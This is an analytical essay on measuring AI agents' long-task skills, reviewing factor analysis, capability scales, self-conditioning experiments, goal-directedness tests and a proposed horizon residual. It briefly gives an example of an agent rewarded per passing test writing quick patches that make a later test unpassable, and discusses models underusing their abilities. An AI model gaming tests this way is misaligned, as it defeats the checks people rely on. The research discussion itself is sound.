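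But in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. Because the model was the same, an index of its general ability can't explain any of that 29-point difference.

Amin's main analysis compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, where repairing software takes many actions, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that each take one answer. The correlation was 0.72 across 34 models from ten companies, and 0.65 for the 23 models in a more carefully checked subset. A correlation that high between such different tasks suggests a substantial general factor, though it leaves about half of the variation in either score unexplained. By Fisher's formula, the 95% interval for the 34 models is about 0.50 to 0.85, but it should be wider because models from the same company aren't independent.

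Part of the unexplained half varies by company. On average, Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on science than their programming scores would suggest, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. A single ability plus random noise wouldn't produce this pattern. However, Amin also reports that letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer changed its result on the same measure by 7.8 points, so some of the apparent specialisation may come from test settings. Even if all of it is real, it separates programming from science and isn't evidence about persistence or dexterity.

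A correlation between two benchmarks is also a limited test, because it doesn't show how other benchmarks correlate. Construct validity, Mitchell's concern about tests borrowed from people, has two parts. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If scores on one correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on the other, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, even though the models can do mathematics.

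In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this reasoning to twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard. GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of conversational agents served as the measures of professional work or agent performance. The other eight tested skills such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and finding information in long texts. Only 96 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting had scores on all twelve. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the four work and agent benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

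Zhu then used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

$$\mathbf{x} = L\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

Here **x** is a model's list of benchmark scores, **f** its hidden abilities and **e** the errors. The matrix L contains the loadings, which set how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. To decide how many abilities the data support, Zhu compared the patterns in the real scores with those in random data of the same size, and only one ability stood out from the random data. When Zhu extracted three abilities anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common.

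The three-factor version offers weak evidence that the skills are distinct from general ability. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, all four work and agent benchmarks depended mainly on the same factor. But that factor had a correlation of 0.67 with one of the others, the estimates were imprecise, and the rule Zhu had set in advance didn't justify extracting three factors.

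Zhu separately tested whether the extra factors helped with prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. For the four work and agent benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The average improvement was at least as large for the other eight benchmarks. A single index therefore misses something, but these results don't tie the missing part to working as an agent.

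Much of the general factor may reflect progress over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between a measure of overall capability and release date across 757 models, but acknowledges that almost any competent measure would do the same. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop included zero.

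### What model size does to the general factor

Kearns thinks researchers have been too quick to treat the main dimension in benchmark scores as an ability. Kearns's thesis, which Zhu's study builds on, criticises two common ways of analysing these scores.

When researchers apply factor analysis, a method borrowed from psychology, to AI models, the factor they label intelligence may actually be model size. Larger models generally perform better, but the standard method doesn't account for size because people have no parameter count. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, such as keeping track of shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. The main factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in scores. It rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

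Kearns also criticizes observational scaling laws, a method from computer science that reduces benchmark scores to a few principal components and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. Principal components have no error term, so the effects of a benchmark's odd wording or answer format are counted as part of a model's ability. Kearns argues that the resulting estimates fit the original benchmarks too closely and transfer less well to new ones. The first component also correlated with model size.

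The proposed remedy, the structured capabilities model, places ability between size and scores:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{w}\ln n + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{b}' = L\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

The number of parameters n influences each ability in **f** through the weights **w**, and **ε** lets models of the same size differ. The abilities determine the scores **b**′, with an error for each benchmark. Before fitting the model, Kearns transforms the raw scores to account for lucky guesses and the S-shaped rise in accuracy.

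With this model, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor. But the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns transformed the scores without adding size to the model, so the transformation seems to have split the factor. Adding size did improve two measures that balance accuracy against simplicity. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard scores, the main factor's share instead rose to 91.8%. The two datasets are very different, but a percentage that can move this far in either direction is a poor guide to how many abilities AI models have.

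In a simpler and more informative calculation in the thesis, Kearns subtracted the effect of model size from every score, and the average correlation between the puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the models' tendency to do well or badly on all the puzzles, but most of that tendency remains, and better data and training methods could easily produce it.

The structured model's gain in predictive accuracy is also uncertain. Its average error on puzzles it hadn't seen was lower than that of observational scaling laws (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one set of puzzles about sequences of events.

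Kearns's principle that known causes of high scores belong in the statistical model is still sensible for studying agent skills. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. But if developers began to train models heavily on long tasks in one year, persistence would have risen with release date, and adjusting for the date would remove a real gain in persistence. Comparing models released within a few months of each other avoids some of this problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

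### Eighteen scales, none of them persistence

Another limitation of factor analysis, the ADeLe Team points out, is that it can detect an ability only if the models differ in it. An ability that all the models share, or all lack, produces no factor. This could explain why factor analysis finds so few abilities. Persistence could be essential for long tasks and still go undetected in a group of models that all give up at about the same point. The models being compared also change with every generation, which may be one reason why three earlier studies found one, two and three factors.

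The team's alternative is to choose the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The team wrote rubrics for 18 scales, and an AI model used them to rate the demands of 16,108 benchmark questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. In a well-known puzzle, for example, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it may rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

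The researchers give the questions to an AI model and plot its success against the level of demand on each scale to get an ability score for each scale. These scores don't depend on which other models they tested. They can also suggest why a model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, however strong it is on the third.

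To forecast which questions a model would get right, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the questions' demand levels. Such predictors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over the 15 models was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks the predictor hadn't seen. Zhou and colleagues report that these predictors beat ones that used the raw text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

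None of the 18 scales is a good match for the three agent skills. *Scales++* (2025) lists 16 of them, which cover five fields of knowledge and mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and verbal expression. The other two measure how unusual a question is and its volume.

The volume scale looks the most like persistence. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten easy additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. No sum is harder than a single easy addition, but there are more chances to slip. The ADeLe Team compares this scale to METR's time horizon. In the toy model of a long task, volume corresponds to the number of steps, whereas persistence is the chance of carrying on at each step. A model that stopped after six sums would get the same score as one that got the seventh wrong.

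For adaptability, the closest ADeLe scales are those for learning new concepts and for recognising what one doesn't know. An adaptable agent needs both, but it also has to act, notice when the result isn't what it expected and change course. A question with a single reply doesn't require this. ADeLe has no real counterpart for dexterity with tools. The ADeLe team acknowledges that the scales predate much more capable agents and invites others to extend them. A new rubric for persistence, for example, might rate a task by how many failed attempts a competent person should expect before succeeding.

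Adding such a scale might well improve forecasts, but that wouldn't prove that persistence is a separate skill. The ADeLe Team says that its initial choice of scales mattered little, as long as researchers then fit a predictive model to real results. Several sets of scales can evidently predict about equally well, so good predictions are weak evidence that any one set names the skills correctly.

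*Agent psychometrics* comes closer to the subject because its data are agents' results on four programming benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In the simplest version, an agent with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty β with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. *Agent psychometrics* adds up the abilities of the model and the harness, and also predicts the difficulty of tasks that no agent has tried, using the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. A language model either converts this material into a long list of numbers or grades the task on 15 features, such as the specialist knowledge required and how easy the result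 is to check. A regression then predicts the difficulty from those numbers or grades.

On all four benchmarks, these forecasts beat a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. The baseline treated all tasks as equally difficult, so beating it shows that the features help predict which tasks are hard, but not that agents differ along only one dimension.

The 15 features describe tasks, and the agent still has a single ability. Two agents with the same θ therefore get identical forecasts on every task, even if one is persistent but clumsy and the other is precise but gives up easily. A multidimensional version would give each agent i several abilities and each task j a weight for each of them:

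$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\left(\sum_k a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}-\beta_j\right)\right]}$$

If skill 1 is persistence, a task with many dead ends should have a large weight a<sub>j1</sub>. If this version predicts new results better than a single θ does, agents must differ in more than overall strength. Researchers would still have to identify the extra abilities, which could just as easily be knowledge of databases and knowledge of graphics.

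### Two tests for every skill

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more direct test in 1959. Researchers measure each trait in at least two ways and compare all the correlations. Two tests of the same trait should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other traits, including those that use the same format.

For agents, an evaluator could build two tests of each skill, one in a world of blocks and one in a computer terminal. The persistence tests might be measuring a block repeatedly and searching logs for a fault that isn't always there. Dexterity could be stacking blocks to a plan and making an exact edit to a file. To test adaptability, the rules for moving blocks or the behaviour of a command could change halfway through. Six tests produce 15 correlations, and the averages might look like one of these invented patterns:

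| Tests compared | Three separate skills | One general ability | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different format (3 pairs) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Different skill, same format (6 pairs) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different skill, different format (6 pairs) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The two persistence tests agree equally well in the first two columns, so their agreement alone doesn't show that persistence is a separate skill. The evidence for that is their lower correlations with the other skills. In the last column, a model that is good with blocks does well on every test that uses them, and an evaluator who tested each skill in only one format could mistake this for a separate skill.

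Brown and colleagues' ten-step test correlates strongly with many of their other evaluations. A test of general ability would too, so these correlations don't show whether the ten-step test measures a distinct skill. Low correlations with some of the other evaluations would suggest that it does.

The evaluator should also check whether the skill scores improve predictions of performance on a long task. This means predicting performance from an index of general ability, then adding the persistence score and seeing whether the predictions improve for models not used in the fitting. Zhu recommends a similar comparison for new benchmarks, alongside factor analysis. The two methods can give different results, as they did in Zhu's data, where extra factors improved prediction but the agent benchmarks did not form their own factor.

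Telling the skills apart takes more models when the skills are less distinct. If we treat the correlations as independent, about 30 models would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.5, but distinguishing 0.9 from 0.85 would take nearly 170. Zhu's leaderboard had only 89 different models with complete scores. Unless the skills are quite distinct, evaluators are unlikely to find enough comparable models to separate them by correlation alone.

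## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Comparing AI models is a weak way to separate skills, because models differ in size, training data, age and much else. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running one model under two conditions that differ in one respect. General ability can't explain a difference in the results, since the model is the same in both. A large enough sample is also easier to get, because the experimenter needs more runs rather than more models. About 80 runs in each condition are usually enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%.

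Experiments like this can test whether a skill is necessary, meaning that weakening it lowers success on the long task. But it is hard to find a change that affects only that skill. Telling an agent that its budget is nearly used up might make it stop sooner, but might also make it skip its checks.

### Carrying out someone else's plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution, by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. It then follows a plan that consists of a sequence of words. In every turn it receives the next word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

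They score the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model did the latest addition correctly, starting from the total it reported on the previous turn. If the correct totals are 40 and then 25, a model that answers 41 and then 26 fails the task but gets the second turn right.

The main experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. In the simple chain model, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95% per step. Here, turn accuracy started near 100% and fell during the run.

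Larger models lasted for many more turns, a difference that short tests of dexterity can miss. A one-turn test would have rated five of these models as practically equal.

When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look up the number assigned to a word, or only to add two numbers, the models were nearly perfect over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when the models were given the numbers and had to keep a running total. It declined most when they also had to look up the numbers. The models had trouble keeping track of the total while doing something else. Neither single-operation test required this, so those tests alone would not have revealed much of the problem.

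### Mistakes planted in the history

A model's turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary runs, since a model that makes many mistakes early will probably make many later simply because it is bad at the task.

Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Any further loss when the share of wrong answers is raised at the same length must come from the mistakes.

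Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. But when the history contained planted mistakes, even the largest of these models became less accurate as the number of mistakes increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a long list of wrong totals most likely continues with another wrong total.

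If an agent's chance of getting a step right depends on how many mistakes are already in the record, two agents with slightly different dexterity can perform very differently over a long run, and a short test will understate the difference.

Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 when all its earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which makes the actions that led to success on practice tasks more likely. It may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. Another possible cause is that the setup deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't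 rule out the first. Asking a model without this reinforcement learning to think step by step did not remove the effect.

Changing the harness to keep only the most recent turns of the conversation also made the models that didn't reason more accurate, because fewer old mistakes remained in view. This works here because the latest total is the only earlier information the task requires. An agent repairing the billing program would soon lose the bug report if the harness cut its history this way.

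Trying to make the models more adaptable by telling them to check their earlier work was less successful. The Gemma models improved in the early turns, but the checking used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the models tested got past about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These models are all at least a year old, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how much reasoning matters. For the same total number of additions, accuracy also depended on how they were divided into turns. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized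 ones. If dividing the same additions differently can change which of two models does better, a single test of execution is unlikely to rank agents reliably on real work.

They describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A running total has only one correct plan, and the agent never has to choose what to do. The task also doesn't measure persistence, because the experimenter sets the number of turns.

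To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic settings, the researchers read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that repeats a bad search forty times may be imitating its own history or may not know a better search. Researchers can't tell which from the logs alone, but they could test it by planting mistakes in the agent's history.

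### Abilities that models have but don't use

Measuring persistence requires a different kind of experiment, in which the agent can stop or cut corners. Everitt and colleagues built the block-measuring and tower-building tests described earlier as parts of such an experiment. They wanted to measure what they call goal-directedness, a model's propensity to use its capabilities to reach the goal it was given.

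They test a model's relevant abilities one at a time, calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it really does. With R for the average result, the formula is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R<sub>random</sub> is the result of acting at random, and R<sub>able</sub> is the result of full use of the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if the result was poor. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated its abilities.

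In the simplest of the larger tasks, the agent has three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It doesn't know their heights, and each measurement contains random error. To find R<sub>able</sub>, the researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors over many runs. They then simulate the larger task 10,000 times, each time adding errors drawn from that record to the true heights of all the blocks, picking the two that seem tallest, and recording their true combined height.

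Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm tall. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best tower is 17 cm. If the simulation gives an average of 16.8 cm and the model's towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (These numbers are invented.)

The other three tasks add more abilities:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
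|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia | Those three, plus building the requested towers |
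| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

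Taking fewer measurements isn't always a mistake. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two only once each, then built the best tower. It didn't need the exact heights of blocks that were obviously too short. The formula scores the towers, not the number of measurements, so skipping unnecessary measurements doesn't lower a model's score. Even so, most models' towers fell short of what their measuring ability should have allowed.

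GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a requested set of towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models when building was the last part of Plan and Execute. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built as well in the larger task as they did when building was their only task. A short test of dexterity would therefore have ranked the two GPT models highest, even though they had no advantage at building in the larger task.

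To test whether a long conversation was enough to make the models worse, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate subtasks in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length wasn't the main problem. Most exceptions involved Gemini 1.5 Flash or cases in which a model was already using its abilities fully.

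### Is persistence a propensity?

The models could measure a block more carefully but often didn't, which suggests that persistence is a propensity. Everitt and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt. On the two-block task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was strongest with five blocks. A sentence of encouragement can't teach a model to measure, so at least part of the shortfall came from what the model tended to do.

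Encouragement closed only part of the gap, and the model remained far below the level its abilities predicted. The rest could be due to a tendency that one sentence of encouragement doesn't override. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times.

The formula corrects only for the abilities that the subtasks test, so the rest could also reflect difficulty combining them. Sinha and colleagues' models could look up numbers and add them, but did badly when they had to do both and remember a total. Similarly, a model might be able to measure blocks and compare towers but not keep track of five uncertain heights while planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the more general objection that consistent failure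 can reflect limited capability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

The control with the Gemini models narrows this down a little. The models did better when the researchers made estimating each block a separate task, even though the models still decided when to stop measuring. In the larger task they therefore probably lacked either the tendency to keep measuring or the judgement to know that they should. A harness can make up for either with a fixed rule ("measure every block ten times"), so an engineer may not care which one was missing. An evaluator looking for early signs of danger should care, because a developer can change a tendency with a new prompt or a little training, whereas a missing ability usually takes more work to add.

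There is also some evidence that the tests measure a distinct trait. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order differed from their ranking by plain performance. It mostly matched how often they rebuilt the falling tower and how many measurements they took, although some of the Gemini models were out of place. But there were only eight models, and every test used blocks, so the shared format could account for some of the agreement. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so it is an open question whether today's agents do less than they are able to in the same way.

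### Changing the length of the task in training

Researchers can also test necessity during training. If long tasks need only the skills that short tasks need, a model that learns those skills on short tasks should be able to do long ones.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed only in how many actions the solution took. They then trained models on these tasks by reinforcement learning. They used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and a web-navigation task. According to *horizon length*, an unofficial LabIndex entry on the study, the number of empty cells sets the length in Sudoku, and the main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B.

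Longer tasks alone were enough to make training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to exploration and credit assignment. Exploration is hard because the model has to succeed by chance before it can learn from a success. If an untrained model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will finish 41% of four-step tasks but only about one in 7,500 forty-step tasks. Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve reward or blame. A run that goes wrong at step 50 after 49 good moves counts as a failure, and training can then make all 50 moves less likely. Compatibly, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces the instability to random noise in the training signal that grows with the number of interactions.

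Two changes made training more stable and improved results on the long tasks. One let the model combine several moves into a single action, such as filling three cells at once. The other divided the goal into subgoals. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of rewarding the model for completing one 3 × 3 box.

Breaking up a task like this is safe in Sudoku, where a correctly filled box can't spoil the rest of the puzzle, but it isn't always safe in other tasks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples in which policies that are good over short stretches don't combine into good long-term behaviour, even with unlimited data and no randomness. That paper covers learning from recorded data, which is a somewhat different setting, but the same problem occurs in software. An agent rewarded for each test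 that passes may write nine quick patches that make the tenth test impossible to pass.

### Whether short practice carries over

Models trained with these shortened horizons also did better on versions of the tasks that were longer than those they had trained on. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalisation. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45.

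The simple chain model predicts much of this result. If every cell is equally hard, a model that solves 90% of puzzles with 25 empty cells should solve 83% of those with 45. High enough accuracy on each move is sufficient, without a separate skill for long tasks. WisPaper also reports that the models had trouble with puzzles that needed solving techniques absent from their training. They had learned to apply familiar rules for longer, which is closer to dexterity than to adaptability.

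*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much less transfer with the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Here the model learned by imitating correct examples of four-stage workflows until it could complete them all. It completed 25% of eight-stage workflows and no sixteen-stage ones.

To help explain this, the researchers showed the model the correct actions up to some point and asked for the next one. Beyond the fourth stage, it was right only 68.8% of the time in eight-stage workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-stage ones. Self-conditioning can't explain these errors, because the history contained no mistakes. At 68.8% accuracy per action, the model would get four more actions right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. It had apparently learned how to do the first four stages rather than a general method for doing any stage.

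The result changed when the model trained directly on workflows of the target length, so the longer tasks weren't beyond it. But longer workflows also produce more and larger files, and the study could not separate the effect of depth from the effect of handling more material. That may be why Sudoku transferred better, since the board stays the same size however many cells are empty. The two studies also used different training methods, so neither shows how well short practice transfers in general.

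Training on short tasks can help a model learn longer ones even when the skill doesn't transfer directly. *h1* (2025) chains simple maths problems together so that each depends on the one before, and trains a model on progressively longer chains, rewarding only the final answer. Its mathematical analysis assumes that practice on shorter chains doesn't improve the model's chance of getting a later step right. The practice still helps because the model reaches the later step more often and so has more chances to learn it. Under these assumptions, lengthening the chains gradually avoids the exponential growth in attempts needed when training starts with full-length chains.

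In the experiments, chains grew longer and accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, also rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. The competition has 30 problems, so this is a gain of about one and a half correct answers on average.

Gradual lengthening also works for agents. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, 2026) starts with short interactions and extends them in stages, and reports results that match or beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across 27 tasks. This makes the order in which models pass precursor tests harder to interpret, since they may pass the short tasks first only because developers trained them in that order.

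### Training for persistence

Other studies keep the task the same and change how long the agent may work on it during training. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gave web agents limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents with the 20-step limit learned slowly at first but eventually did better on a complicated content-management site, where an agent has to explore. They did hardly any better on a simpler discussion forum. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 helped on AppWorld, where tasks can involve several apps, but made results worse and training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. Practice at working longer seems to help mainly on tasks that benefit from longer work, so one persistence score may not suit every kind of work.

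*LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a search agent with room for 128,000 tokens of text per run, then repeated the training with 64,000 and all other settings unchanged. The share of runs that ended in a valid answer fell from 99.88% to 66.97%. The agent with less room kept running out of space during training, and eventually its responses became much shorter and it used its tools much less. The limit had cut off its longer searches before they could succeed, so it had little opportunity to learn that they were worthwhile. An evaluator who saw only the finished agent might mistake this effect of the limit for a lack of persistence. Some runs may also have failed to give a valid answer only because they ran out of space.

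None of these experiments raises only persistence. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) trained a model on long runs at a computer's command line, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. The model also improved at customer service and office automation. We would expect this if long runs teach persistence or error recovery, which are useful in any job. But the model's general reasoning improved too, so better general ability could explain the same gains.

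A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on tasks of equal difficulty and penalise only one copy for stopping too early or too late. Both would then attempt the same long tasks and the same single-answer questions. If the penalised copy did better than the other on the long tasks but not on the questions, that would be strong evidence that persistence is a separate skill and that long tasks depend on it.

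## Success on separate stages compared with success on the whole task

Stages are parts of the long task, so they resemble it much more closely than single-skill tests do. An evaluator can therefore check quite directly whether short tests predict long-task success, by running an agent on each stage from a correct starting point, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with the success rate of full runs. If the two agree, short tests of the stages are enough. If full runs do worse, something goes wrong only when the agent does all the stages in one run, and short tests of any kind could easily miss it.

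Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose this comparison as a standard check. They argue that a fall in success on longer tasks does not by itself show that agents have a special weakness at long work, though researchers often conclude that it does. The simple chain model predicts the same fall without any such weakness, and long tasks may also contain harder stages.

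### The horizon residual

Suppose a programming agent has to make four repairs, and it succeeds at each one 80% of the time when attempting it separately. It should then complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An agent that finishes 41% of full runs has no special problem with long tasks, even though that is about half its success rate on a single repair. If it finishes only 10%, the errors it makes on separate repairs can't explain the shortfall.

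To define the measure, let qᵢ be the agent's chance of passing stage i from a checkpoint, a saved starting point at which all the earlier stages are complete. The checkpoint fixes the state of the files, the history the model can see, the information it receives and its budget. The prediction and the horizon residual are

$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

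In the example, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so full runs succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted. The model and harness must be the same in both kinds of run.

A residual of zero means that the success rates on separate stages correctly predict the success rate on the whole task. If the agent had finished 60% of full runs, the residual would be −0.38. The residual can be negative because a full run has some advantages. For example, an agent may discover during the third repair that its first was wrong and go back to fix it, which the product doesn't allow for. When agents can retry or take several routes, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the possible paths instead of multiplying the stage success rates.

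The comparison provides little information when the predicted success rate is close to zero. With a 30% chance of success at each of four stages, the product is below 1%, so it would not be surprising if an agent failed every one of 50 full runs.

Even in the original example, the residual is hard to measure precisely. With mᵢ separate runs of stage i and m₀ full runs, its variance is roughly

$$\sum_i \frac{1-q_i}{m_i q_i} + \frac{1-P_{\text{observed}}}{m_0 P_{\text{observed}}}$$

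if all the runs are independent. Fifty runs of each repair and 50 full runs give a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 2.29, so the agent could be falling short of the prediction by a factor of anywhere from 1.7 to 10. Nine-tenths of that variance comes from the full runs, which are also the expensive ones. The residual can therefore show whether cheap tests are good enough, but measuring it isn't cheap.

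### Locating a gap without explaining it

An evaluator who also checks each stage during the full runs can find out where the gap appears. Let rᵢ be the chance of passing stage i in a full run that has passed all the earlier stages. The residual is then a sum with one term for each stage:

$$\Gamma_H = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Peng and colleagues give example terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. The third term, the largest, means that an agent that makes this repair 80% of the time when tested on it separately makes it only 44% of the time in a full run.

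The trouble may have started earlier, though. The first repair could have passed its own tests but left the code in a state that made the third one harder. The long record of commands and results might be distracting the model, or the model might be repeating its earlier mistakes, as in the self-conditioning experiments. A lack of persistence could also produce the same number, since an agent that tends to stop after two hours of work would do well on every separate repair because it starts each one fresh.

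Finding the cause takes an experiment, such as clearing the conversation between repairs while leaving the code alone. Without one, even a large difference in success rates can have more than one explanation. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software tasks. None of the 71 runs in which the harness condensed the conversation succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost something important, or the harness may mostly have condensed runs that were already going badly.

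### Agents that inherit their own work

Peng and colleagues did not measure any residuals themselves, and none of the nine studies they reviewed carried out the whole procedure. Two of those studies come close, because they ran the same agents starting both from correct code and from code the agents had changed.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, whose fixes change overlapping code. It tested seven models under two main conditions. In the first, the researchers installed the project's own fixes for all the earlier bugs before the agent began. In the second, the agent started each bug in a new conversation, from the code its previous fixes had left. Models solved an average of 58.9% of bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

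Harder bugs later in the chain don't explain the fall, as the results for GPT-5.5 show:

| GPT-5.5 | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Every bug in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 23.7% |
| From its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% | 22.7% |

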